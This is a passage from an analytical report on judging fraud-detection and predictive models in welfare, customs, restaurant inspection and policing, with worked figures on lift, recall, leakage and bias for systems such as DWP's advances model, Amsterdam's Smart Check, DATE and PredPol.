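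According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, the model was "around 3 times more effective at identifying fraud risk" than random choice in 2024–25. DWP ran the comparison itself, but the design is better than that of the American airport study. Officials receive a mixture of high-risk requests and requests from a stratified random sample, meaning one drawn separately from different groups of claimants. They don't see a risk score and aren't told which requests came from the model, so they have no reason to look harder at the ones it picked.

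The record includes the ratio but not the rates behind it. DWP estimated that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million for the year, which sets a rough ceiling on those rates. At most 7.5% of the money was lost to fraud or error. If the random sample was typical, no more than about 22% of flagged requests involved either, so at least three in four flagged claimants were entitled to the money they asked for. A hit here is only an official's decision to decline a request. The department hasn't proved fraud in every case, and the claimant can apply again.

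DWP doesn't know the base rate, although a random sample should reveal it. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) quotes the department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, telling Parliament that "we do not have a formal random enquiry programme in place" to measure the share of requests that are fraudulent. The control group may be too small, or may include too many requests from some groups of claimants. Either fault would also weaken the threefold claim, because the base rate is its denominator. If the control group had 1,000 requests and officials declined 20, that count could vary from about 11 to 29 by chance alone, so a measured lift of 3 could be anything from about 2 to 5.

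The savings from DWP's Universal Credit anti-fraud model are small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that it directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 declined requests. If the model's lift was 3 throughout, referring the same number of requests at random would have led to about 2,300 refusals. The model would then account for about 4,700 additional refusals, worth less than about £3.3 million. DWP didn't answer when Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool.

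Recall also can't be calculated without the base rate. If £60 million a year was still getting through, the model was stopping less than 3% of the fraud, but if almost nothing was getting through, it may have been stopping a large share of what was left. DWP credits the model with contributing to a fall in fraud, but its estimates of that fraud were £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen.

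DWP's own fairness assessment found that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect". It was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although officials declined a smaller share of those requests. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, though officials declined the same share of both. The department promised to retrain the model. In September 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published a letter from DWP about a new assessment of the model's effectiveness.

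### What tilts a comparison with random selection

Other welfare agencies also check some claims at random. Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018), a report by Sweden's social insurance agency, covers both targeted and random checks on the benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. The two can be compared fairly only if staff check both groups equally thoroughly and count the same things as errors.

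American tax audits fail the first condition in the opposite direction from the customs service's COMPEX programme. The random searches in COMPEX were hurried, whereas research audits of tax returns are more thorough than operational ones, which makes a model's lift look too small. Suppose 10% of taxpayers underpay, and a model picks a group in which 30% do, so its true lift is 3. Research auditors find every underpayment, but operational auditors look at only one or two items on a return and find half. The operational hit rate is then 15%, and dividing it by the research hit rate of 10% gives a lift of 1.5.

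Elzayn and colleagues avoided the problem by judging every simulated rule on research audits. Their figures therefore show what each rule would find if ordinary auditors were as thorough as research auditors. Ordinary audits can also overstate what taxpayers owe. The IRS does about 70% of audits by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply, so some of the people it records as wrongly claiming the credit did qualify for it.

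Comparing rates measured in different units causes another error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims DWP examined under a separate programme, Targeted Case Review, were incorrect in 2024–25. It also reports an overpayment rate of 9.7% for Universal Credit. Dividing the first figure by the second does not give a valid lift of 2, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of money. A claim that is wrong by £5 counts fully towards the first but adds very little to the second. The two kinds of measure can differ in practice, as the programme's hit rate was lower than DWP had expected but its savings were 11% higher.

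Beating random choice is also easier than beating experienced officials, which is the test that Amsterdam's welfare department set for its model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was meant to replace the initial review in which staff decide which welfare applications to pass to an investigator. An investigator can ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

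Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the algorithm. Lighthouse, a Dutch investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The journalists designed their own tests. The city ran them on its confidential data and sent back the totals, so the journalists had to trust its figures. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

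The model scored each application on 15 features and flagged those above 0.56. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners. The old process was instead biased against women. The city then reweighted the training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared.

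It is hard to judge a model's bias from a single rate. The original model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch. But its flags were right more often for the non-Dutch, 66.7% of the time against 60.4%, so a comparison of hit rates would suggest that it treated the Dutch more harshly.

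From June to August 2023 the corrected model screened all new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction: Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but about the same share found a problem as under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the model, which had failed on fairness and on the goal of investigating fewer people.

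The training data probably explain much of the rise in investigations. More than half of the past cases were worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. When half of all cases are positive, a score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.3 to 1. If the true share is 7%, the same evidence implies odds of about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. A threshold that looked like "more likely than not" would therefore have flagged many applicants who were probably fine. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the threshold, but that doing so wouldn't explain why the bias had reversed.

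The pilot result is weaker evidence against the model than it seems. Hit rates normally fall as an office investigates more people, so keeping the same hit rate over a larger number may mean that the model ranked applicants slightly better than staff did. Nobody can check this, because the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, and the two hit rates therefore come from different months and different applicants. If the city had left a random half of the applications to its staff, it could have compared the two methods directly by September.

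### Chicago's restaurant inspections

Chicago's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and food shops, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it began using a model to decide which to visit first. It announced that, in a test, the model had found restaurants with critical violations about seven days earlier on average and had placed 69% of them in the first half of the inspections.

The city tested the model by reordering 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 as the model would have. This back-test is better than most because the model only changes the order of visits, and inspectors had already visited every restaurant in the test, so no results were missing. The model's order put about 1.4 times as many violations in the first half of the inspections as a random order, which would put 50% there.

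Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic re-examined the claim in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), using the city's published code and data. Their most serious finding concerns the inspectors, whom the city had sorted into six colour-coded groups by how strongly each one predicted violations. The model used the group of whoever had last visited a restaurant. The purple group had cited critical violations in 40.6% of visits, and the brown group in 2.4%.

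The last inspector's color group was the most influential information in the model. A critical violation at the last inspection multiplied a restaurant's odds of another by about 1.5, while a last visit from a purple inspector multiplied them by 4.7. A restaurant last visited by a purple inspector had about 17 times the odds of an otherwise identical restaurant last visited by a brown one. The model ranked all 99 restaurants last visited by a purple inspector among its first 234, and 43 of those 99 received a critical citation.

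Purple inspectors may have visited dirtier restaurants, or they may have been stricter. Kannan and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they cite research from other places where inspectors differed widely. If strict inspectors tend to return to the same restaurants, the model would score well by predicting which inspector would visit. Some of the seven-day gain would then come from moving strict inspectors' visits earlier, which wouldn't benefit diners.

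The test also assumes that an inspector would have found the same violations on a different day. Kannan and colleagues found that violations involving food temperature were more common in warmer months, so moving a visit could change its result. The test covered only two months, which limits this effect.

Nobody knows when inspectors would have reached each restaurant without the model, so its effect in daily use is harder to measure. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the model caught problems sooner, inspections prompted by complaints should find no more violations than before. After 2015, the hit rates of both routine and complaint inspections rose. City staff said changes they had made after feedback from the state health department could explain the rise, so the higher routine hit rate can't be credited to the model either.

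Chicago also tried a rival system, FINDER, which used Google users' searches and locations to spot restaurants that might be making people ill. Between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found violations, against 22.7% of routine inspections. But FINDER prompted 132 inspections, which found about 69 restaurants with violations, while the 9,495 routine inspections found about 2,150. FINDER looks for places where customers already seem to have fallen ill, whereas routine inspections are meant to happen before anyone does.

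## Machine-learning targeting in customs: tests on past records and field trials

Most customs offices open only a few percent of shipments, so few could test a model the way Chicago tested its restaurant model. Nigeria's customs service, however, inspected nearly every import and gave researchers five years of results. A fraud model called DATE did extremely well on those records in a back-test, which runs a model on past cases without using it to choose inspections. There is much less evidence about how such models perform in a working port.

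### How a customs fraud model works

The model's input is the import declaration, which lists the goods' value, origin, quantity, weight and tax due, the companies involved, the customs office, and a tariff code that identifies the kind of goods. Fraud usually means a false entry in one of these fields. An importer may understate the price, or declare a television (8% duty) as a computer monitor (0%). A model that uses only declarations can't detect undeclared goods.

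Programmers add features that make false entries easier to spot, such as the price per kilogram, the ratio of tax to value, and each importer's history. In the DATE model, importers with the highest tenth of past fraud rates get a risk indicator of 1, and everyone else gets 0.

Many customs models use decision trees, which sort declarations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a shipment weighs more than 100 kilograms. XGBoost, a popular method, builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. According to *GraphFC*, customs services in India and China have used decision trees and neural networks that outperformed rules written by officials.

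DATE came out of BACUDA, a data analysis project that the World Customs Organization (WCO) launched in 2019. DATE processes a customs declaration in three stages.

1. The declaration passes through 100 small trees and ends up at one end point in each, so it matches 100 short rules.
2. A neural network decides how much weight each rule deserves for this importer and this kind of goods, using a technique called attention. A low price per kilogram might mean little for second-hand clothes and a lot for phones.
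3. The network produces two predictions, the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would raise.

WCO (2020) compares the model to the head of a targeting centre who reads reports from 100 analysts and gives the most weight to the analysts who know the importer and the goods.

### DATE's results on Nigerian records

Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) used 1,932,151 declarations from 2013 to 2017 to build and test their model, *DATE*. They trained and tuned it on the declarations from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on 276,440 from 2017, of which 2.24%, or about 6,190, were fraudulent. The table shows the results of ranking declarations by DATE's estimated probability of fraud. The hits and the last column are calculated from the published rates.

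| Share inspected | Hits | Hit rate | Recall | Share of recoverable duty found | Hit rate of the extra inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,561 | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% | |
| 2% | 4,467 | 80.8% | 72.1% | 67.1% | 69% |
| 5% | 5,359 | 38.8% | 86.5% | 84.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 5,595 | 20.2% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 1.7% |

At a 1% inspection rate, the lift is about 41. But an office that went from inspecting 5% of declarations to 10% would open about 13,800 more shipments and find about 235 more frauds. Those extra inspections would have a lower hit rate than random inspections of all declarations, because the model would already have picked out most of the frauds in the first 5%.

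The study's abstract reports that inspecting 1% of declarations gave a hit rate of 92.7% and found 49.3% of the recoverable duty. Both figures are correct, but they come from different ways of ranking the declarations. Ranking by probability of fraud gave a hit rate of 92.7% and found 45.0% of the duty, while ranking by expected duty gave 82.3% and 49.3%.

Simpler methods also did well on some measures. XGBoost alone had a hit rate of 90.0% at a 1% inspection rate, nearly as good as DATE's, but it found only 24.6% of the duty. Targeting the importers with the worst records had a hit rate of 11.4%. Inspecting the most valuable 5% of shipments had a hit rate of 2.1%, slightly worse than chance, yet it found 35% of the duty because fraud on an expensive shipment costs the treasury more. The test couldn't compare DATE with officers' own choices because officers inspected nearly everything instead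 of selecting shipments.

### What the Nigerian test assumed

The Nigerian records largely avoid the selective labels problem, since officers recorded a result for nearly every declaration. But how accurate the labels are depends on how thorough the inspections were. The data averaged more than 1,000 declarations a day, even excluding those that covered several kinds of goods, and officers who have to inspect everything may inspect much of it hastily.

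Kim and colleagues disclosed a more serious fault. When officers catch an undervalued import, the customs system stores both the importer's figures and the officers' corrected ones. A technical glitch prevented the customs service from extracting the original figures, so the researchers had to use the corrected ones for the frauds. If an importer declared a $10,000 car at $6,000, for example, the model would get the suspiciously low figure at the port but the $10,000 figure in the test data. On average, the fraudulent declarations had values and taxes 66% higher than a typical declaration. The model could therefore have scored well through what machine-learning researchers call leakage, by recognising traces of the officers' corrections, which don't exist until an inspection is over.

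To check for this, Kim and colleagues multiplied the values and taxes of the frauds by 0.6, which brought them roughly into line with the rest. The hit rate at a 1% inspection rate stayed at about 93%, and the share of duty found at a 5% inspection rate fell from 84.0% to 77.7%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because multiplying value and tax by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, and DATE uses that ratio. The researchers expected a live test to settle the question, because the model would then see declarations before any officer had corrected them.

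### Recall of frauds that officers already found

Recall is harder to measure than the hit rate because its denominator includes frauds that nobody found. In the earlier example, an office had 1,000,000 declarations and 10,000 violations, and its officers inspected 50,000 declarations and found 1,500 violations. A vendor tests its model on the inspected declarations and reports that it flagged 1,200 of the 1,500, a recall of 80%, but this covers only the frauds that officers had already found. The model's true recall is 12% if it would have flagged none of the other 8,500 violations, and 97% if it would have flagged them all. The true figure is likely to be below 80%, because a model trained on officers' finds will probably be best at the kinds of fraud they already recognise.

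WCO's *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* (2022) makes a claim of just this size for a lighter BACUDA model built with XGBoost. The model had a recall of 79.9% and a hit rate of 20.8%, and WCO expected it to detect "about 80% of the entire illicit transactions". But the project team had trained it on 100,000 synthetic declarations with synthetic inspection results, so the 80% is the share of artificial frauds that the model detected. If the synthetic results imitate real inspections, they leave out any fraud that officers missed.

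The figure also depends on a very high inspection rate. WCO said the model would triple the hit rate from 7% to 20.8%, which is a lift of about 3. At that lift, a recall of 80% means inspecting more than a quarter of all declarations. WCO described this as cutting inspections to a third, which is an improvement only for an office that inspects everything. An office that could inspect 5% of declarations would have a recall of about 15% at the same lift, though its lift would probably be higher if it inspected only the top scores. The model's figures have still become a benchmark, and *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025) aims to improve on them by reducing false positives.

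*Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* (2025), by Tchila, Agbanho and Bouwe, three employees of the country's revenue office, tested five kinds of model on about 1.6 million real declarations from 2017 to 2022. XGBoost had the highest hit rate, 83%, with a recall of 75%. Since 3.3% of the declarations were labelled fraudulent, these figures imply that Togo could inspect about 3% of declarations and still find three quarters of the fraud it was already finding. At the time it was sending 33.8% of declarations for physical inspection and another 16.5% for a document check.

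Both the labels and the inputs make that conclusion unreliable. Tchila and colleagues labelled a declaration fraudulent if an officer had raised the tax due, and clean otherwise. About half of all declarations went through the green and blue channels, which release goods without a check at the border, so most frauds there would count as clean.

The model also received the clearance channel as an input. Officers found fraud in 3.3% of red-channel declarations and 1.0% of green ones, partly because they check the red ones. A model can therefore raise its score by learning which declarations officers check, much as Chicago's model may have learned which inspectors were strict. The model was also told whether the inspection certificate had an entry and whether the documents were in order. Officers may record both during the check, in which case the model would not have them when choosing what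 to inspect.

According to the study's conclusion, about 99% of the declarations that the model predicted to be fraudulent were fraudulent, but the figure in its results is 83% at best. The 99% may come from a different measure, the area under the curve, which was 0.99 for XGBoost. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent declaration scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

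Togo's researchers also used mirror analysis to look for fraud that officers had missed, comparing the imports that Togo recorded in 2020 with the exports to Togo that its trading partners recorded. The gaps suggested fraud in printed cotton, mobile phones, second-hand clothes and rice, and about 70% of the suspected fraud in the priority goods involved false tariff codes. Mirror gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, and a gap for a whole category doesn't show which importers committed fraud. But an agency could use them to find kinds of fraud that its inspectors miss and that inspection records therefore can't reveal.

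### DATE when it chooses its own training data

For its Nigerian test, DATE was trained on nearly complete inspection results. Once an office cuts its inspections, the model learns only from the shipments it picks. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) simulated this change with records from three African countries, labelled M, N and T, that inspected nearly everything. Country N is apparently Nigeria, since the dates and the number of imports match.

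Each simulation began with one month of data and full inspection. The inspection rate then fell by 10 percentage points a week until it reached 10%, and stayed there for years. Every week the model picked declarations, received the recorded results for only those, and retrained. One version, called pure exploitation, inspected only DATE's top picks. Others used 90% of inspections on DATE's picks and 10% on exploration, or inspections chosen to learn something new.

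The researchers tried several ways to explore, the simplest of which was to choose declarations at random. Their own method, gATE, picks a varied set of declarations, favouring those that the model is unsure about and that could bring in a lot of duty. If DATE has recently performed badly, gATE switches to random choice, partly to protect against importers who have worked out what the model ignores.

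The table gives the extra duty found in the last 13 weeks as a share of what a perfect selector would have found with the same number of inspections.

| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 0.42m | 1.93m | 4.17m |
| Base rate of fraud | 1.64% | 4.12% | 8.16% |
| Random inspection only | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| DATE only | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.156 |
| 90% DATE, 10% random | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.567 |
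| 90% DATE, 10% gATE | 0.608 | 0.837 | 0.575 |

In country T, DATE on its own ended up barely better than random inspection. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias because the model kept selecting importers already in its data while trade patterns changed. For example, two countries had been the main suppliers of one category of goods, but a third took over from 2017.

In country T, DATE found much less fraud when it searched narrowly. Each version inspected 410,949 declarations over the simulation. Without exploration, DATE drew all of them from 1,392 importers, and about 12% were fraudulent. The version with exploration inspected goods from thousands more importers, and about 28% of its picks were fraudulent. It skipped 255,221 of the declarations that DATE picked without exploration, more than half of them. Only 5.9% of these were fraudulent, which is below the country's base rate,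 so random selection would have found more fraud.

One importer in country T filed 59 transactions between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated office inspected none. An exploratory inspection then found a $71 underpayment. The retrained model later detected a $2,387 underpayment by the same importer.

Exploring produced nearly the same gain whichever method was used. gATE beat random exploration by 0.008 in country T and did slightly worse in the other two countries, and Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with a simple method. The best amount of exploration varied more, from 1% of inspections in country M to 30% in country T, measured in the 120th week, and an office can't know in advance which amount will work best in its country.

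Exploration also has theoretical support. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, shows that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can make learning inconsistent, meaning the model's estimates may never settle on the truth, however many claims it is trained on. It proposes choosing claims at random, with higher odds for the more suspicious ones, much like the weighted lottery for tax audits. Countries could also share knowledge. In *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, a test on more than 8 million past declarations suggested that this could improve fraud detection by a factor of 2 to 11.

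The simulation is still a back-test, although a much better one than a single split into training and test years. Its data come from a period when importers expected nearly every shipment to be inspected. If they knew that nine in ten would go unopened, they might cheat more or in different ways.

### Live use in Nigeria

Kim, Tsai and colleagues planned a live test of DATE at two Nigerian ports, Tin Can in Lagos and Onne near Port Harcourt, which handled nearly 41% of the country's trade. In the first phase, they would compare the model's predictions with the results of ordinary inspections. In the second, officers would see the predictions before inspecting, to test whether this helped them find more fraud. In the third, customs would inspect fewer shipments, and the researchers would weigh the time and money saved against any lost duty.

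This order is sensible because the first phase would reveal leakage before anyone relied on the model. The second phase would need a comparison, either with officers who don't see the predictions or with randomly chosen shipments that officers inspect without them. Otherwise, a change in the traffic might explain any improvement.

The pilot began in March 2020. The WCO described a different comparison, in which analysts would use BACUDA's algorithms on imports through Tin Can and traditional methods on imports through Onne. The two ports may differ in their goods, importers and officers, so a higher hit rate at Tin Can would not show that the algorithms were better unless the gap appeared only after the algorithms were introduced.

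The follow-up study reports one lesson from the pilot, that changing trade patterns "could be fatal to the model performance". It gives no hit rates from the ports, so the pilot can't be compared with the 92.7% from the back-test. But changing trade patterns were the researchers' main reason for developing gATE.

Nigeria has since introduced a clearance system of its own, called B'Odogwu. According to BusinessDay, it is live in 34 customs commands and should reduce smuggling by flagging suspicious declarations in real time. The benefits officials described to the newspaper were independence from foreign contractors and possible one-hour clearance for compliant traders, neither of which is evidence that the flags find fraud.

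### The Madagascar experiment

A randomised trial in Madagascar provides stronger field evidence, although it tested giving inspectors better information, not using a model to choose inspections. For *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (2020), Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues worked with the customs service and GasyNet, a public-private partnership that gives every import declaration a risk score. The trial covered only high-risk declarations, so the screen had already flagged both the treated and untreated groups.

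From October 2018 to February 2019, GasyNet chose 24 of these declarations at random each working day. Analysts in the customs risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them, ideally with a suggested price and references to similar shipments. Before the trial, the unit's comments had often been missing or copied from GasyNet. A separate random group of declarations carried a message telling inspectors that auditors would review their handling.

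The main comparison was between 992 declarations with detailed comments and 4,733 without. Inspectors reported fraud in 3.2% of the declarations without comments, and the comments raised that rate by 3.1 percentage points. The comments also increased the tax collected by about 1%. They lengthened clearance times by about 27% and raised the share of declarations whose goods inspectors scanned by 10.6 percentage points, which is about three and a half extra scans for each extra fraud report.

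Only comments that mentioned a price, a weight or an earlier shipment led to more fraud reports and more tax. Vaguer comments caused as many extra scans and delays without a significant gain in either. Analysts may have written specific comments mainly where the fraud was more obvious, but a second analysis that allowed for this gave similar results. The audit message made inspectors scan more goods, but they found no more fraud and collected no more tax.

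The trial had some weaknesses. Declarations with detailed comments were slightly more undervalued than the others, so the researchers adjusted for the differences. Comments on the untreated declarations seem to have improved too, which would make the measured effect too small. Inspectors also decide for themselves whether to report fraud, and the researchers couldn't measure whether some used the comments to demand bribes from honest importers. Interviews with traders turned up a few such complaints but no sign of a general increase.

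### Why inspectors may not act on a good flag

Chalendard and colleagues also studied a more expensive kind of help, in which GasyNet's experts abroad estimated the true value of the goods. GasyNet didn't choose these cases at random, so the researchers used differences between ports and months in how often declarations with the same risk score received the advice. They estimated that the advice raised fraud reports by 21.7 percentage points and tax by 5.2%. It cost roughly $250 per declaration and brought in about $441.

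That is a good return, but inspectors recovered only a small part of what was missing. The gap between the declared and advised values averaged about 37%, and the advice led inspectors to raise the value by 4.9%, roughly an eighth of the gap. They also responded less when more money was at stake. When an importer had declared about half the advised value, inspectors raised it by about 22% if the tax at stake was under $10,000, and by about 10% if it was more.

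Corruption is the most likely explanation, because honest inspectors should have done the opposite. Inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, and a senior civil servant told the researchers that some received more than $200,000 a year in informal payments. Only 6% of the inspectors they surveyed said that customs punished unethical behaviour. Even a model that identified every fraud would have relied on these inspectors to act on its flags.

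Corruption can also damage the records that a model learns from. If an inspector takes a bribe and reports a fraudulent shipment as clean, a model trained on that record will learn to rate the importer as low-risk. A back-test against the same records would then count the model's failure to flag the importer as correct. An article on the World Bank's development blog adds that inspectors in corrupt systems may improve their fraud figures by targeting traders without political connections. They would catch real fraud, and their hit rate could look excellent, while the most profitable frauds continued.

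Methods that compare officers with each other face a similar danger, because they depend on cases being assigned to officers at random. Official rules at Madagascar's main port required random assignment, but *Corruption in Customs* found that some people had manipulated it. The diverted declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to report fraud in them and cleared them faster. The scheme cost about 3% of all the tax collected. When an outside body took over the assignments, a new kind of manipulation appeared. An analyst who assumed random assignment could have concluded from these records that some of the riskiest shipments were among the safest.

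## Field experiments in predictive policing

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to decide where police go or whom they watch. Trials of it usually measure crime rather than hit rates, because a patrol can prevent the crime that was forecast. A smuggled shipment is in its container whether or not an officer opens it, but a burglar who sees a police car outside may never break in. The street is then quiet, just as it would be after a false alarm, so hit rates can't be used to distinguish a successful patrol from a wrong forecast.

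Suppose a forecast picks 100 streets, and 20 of them would have a burglary this week if the police stayed away. If patrols prevent half of those burglaries, the records will show a hit rate of 10%, although the true rate was 20%. If patrols prevent them all, the forecast will look worthless. Counting arrests can instead make a forecast look too accurate, because officers find more drug offences wherever they spend more time, as in the simulated patrols in Oakland. The trials therefore mostly count crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft.

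Apart from any effect on neighbouring streets, a forecast can help prevent only the crime that falls in the places it picks:

share of crime prevented = share of crime in the predicted places × share of that crime that patrols prevent

The effect on a city's crime depends on the forecast's recall, which is the share of crime that falls in the predicted places, and on how much of that crime patrols prevent. If 5% of the city's crime falls in those places and patrols prevent half of it, crime in the city falls by 2.5%. When a trial finds no effect, the forecast may have been no better than what the police already used, officers may not have gone to the predicted places, or the patrols may not have deterred anyone.

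### Three randomised trials

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, tested the algorithm behind PredPol, the program in the Oakland simulation, in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. The algorithm comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock can trigger others nearby. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres square and gives each a risk score:

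risk = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, estimated from the past year, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. In Los Angeles, the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a map of 20 boxes, and officers received one of the two maps at random each day. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. In Kent, officers received neither map, so that trial measured only the accuracy of the forecasts.

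The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and tested it in 2012. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND, a research institute, in 2014. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of several ways of patrolling the places picked by HunchLab, a commercial program.

| | Los Angeles | Shreveport | Philadelphia |
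|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers or police randomised | 510 days across three police divisions | 6 districts | 20 districts |
| Treatment | Patrols in the algorithm's boxes | Overtime patrols in blocks the model rated as high-risk | Telling officers about the boxes, alone or with a marked or unmarked car |
| Comparison | Patrols in an analyst's boxes | Overtime patrols where property crimes had recently clustered | Ordinary policing without the software |
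| Crimes counted | Burglary, car theft and theft from cars across the division | Property crime across the district | Property or violent crime in and around the boxes |

The Los Angeles and Kent paper has seven authors. Five held stock in PredPol, including two who had founded the company, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trials. The paper discloses the stock. This financial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to check which claims the design supports. Ratcliffe and colleagues had no financial interest in HunchLab, although one of them ran the Philadelphia police's patrol operations during the trial. The US National Institute of Justice funded the trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia.

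### Does the forecast beat an analyst?

Mohler and colleagues compared the forecasts' accuracy, testing each one on days when officers weren't using it so that patrols couldn't prevent the crimes it predicted. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside each forecast's boxes.

| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
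| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm's boxes in Maidstone had a lift of about 85 over random choice, because they covered only 0.11% of its 393 square kilometres. The analyst's boxes had a lift of about 60. The comparison with the analyst matters more to a police force deciding whether to buy the software, and the algorithm beat the analyst by a factor of 1.4 in Maidstone, 1.7 in Sevenoaks and 2.2 in Los Angeles. The counts were small (60 crimes against 42 in Maidstone, for example), but chance is unlikely to explain an advantage in all three places.

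The analysts may have been easy to beat. Those in Los Angeles spent up to two hours a day placing boxes, mostly near recent crimes, and only 27% of their boxes in the Southwest division appeared again the next day, compared with 97% of the algorithm's. After a month, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still there. A simple map of the past week's crimes did about as well as the analysts in all three places. The algorithm used a year of data, so its advantage could have come largely from identifying places that always have a lot of crime. A map that counted a year's crimes would also identify those places with little effort, but the trial didn't include one. Mohler and colleagues do cite back-tests in which similar models beat standard maps of crime hot spots.

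Evidence from Shreveport supports this explanation. The predicted blocks there changed so little from month to month that officers looking at new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. The model also overestimated the risk. Its red blocks were supposed to have at least a 60% chance of a property crime in the coming month, but only about 25% of them had one when the police tested the model on records from 2011.

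The Philadelphia trial didn't compare its software, HunchLab, with an analyst. In the five control districts, officers couldn't see the boxes where HunchLab predicted crime. Those boxes and the blocks around them covered 6.8% of the area and contained 13.9% of the property crime, a lift of about 2. The researchers limited the software by requiring three boxes per district on every shift, even in quiet districts. HunchLab's developers also added some randomness, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. On about 40% of the days in the control districts, no property crime occurred during the shift for the software to predict.

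### Do officers act on it?

Officers in Los Angeles were told to visit the boxes on their maps when they had time. They spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analysts', about half an hour per box in both cases. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because officers couldn't tell the maps apart, they had no reason to try harder on the algorithm's days.

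Shreveport's plan relied on monthly meetings where commanders would agree on what officers should do in the predicted blocks, but the meetings never took place. Two of the three treated districts shared a command and used dedicated teams to stop people for minor violations and ask them about property crime. The third district focused on drugs and truancy and let its patrols answer ordinary calls. Officers' overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the first three months to about 400 a month after that, which they blamed on illness, holidays, more attractive overtime elsewhere and a shortage of cars with air conditioning.

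The patrols also subjected people to police stops, a drawback that crime figures don't measure. Over the seven months, officers in the treated districts filled in 786 cards, each recording a stop of someone they thought was acting suspiciously.

In Philadelphia, researchers rode along on 101 shifts with the cars dedicated to patrolling the predicted areas, or boxes. At least half of the cars spent less than four of the eight hours in their boxes. Each box was little bigger than a city block and many streets were one-way, so officers repeatedly had to drive out of a box and circle back. Ratcliffe and colleagues therefore also counted crimes in the surrounding blocks. Some officers suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars. The ride-alongs didn't cover the districts where officers only heard about the boxes at roll call, so nobody knows whether those officers changed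 their routes.

### Does crime fall?

The best-known result from these trials is that patrols using the algorithm in Los Angeles reduced crime by 7.4%. To get this figure, Mohler and colleagues fitted a line relating daily crimes in a division to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. On days when the algorithm chose the boxes, each extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1% to 14% for the reduction.

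The 7.4% reduction in crime is relative to an estimate of crime with no patrols in any boxes, not to the analysts' results. On the analysts' days, 1,000 minutes of patrol were associated with about half a crime fewer, which wasn't statistically significant. The paper emphasises that only the algorithm's result was significant, but that doesn't show that the two differed. The algorithm's advantage was about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, and the published standard errors give a 95% range from 0.8 crimes worse to 1.8 crimes better.

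Some summaries of the research omit this distinction. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department registry of programme evaluations, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant difference from the analysts' patrols. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of police research, rates the study "Very Rigorous; Effective".

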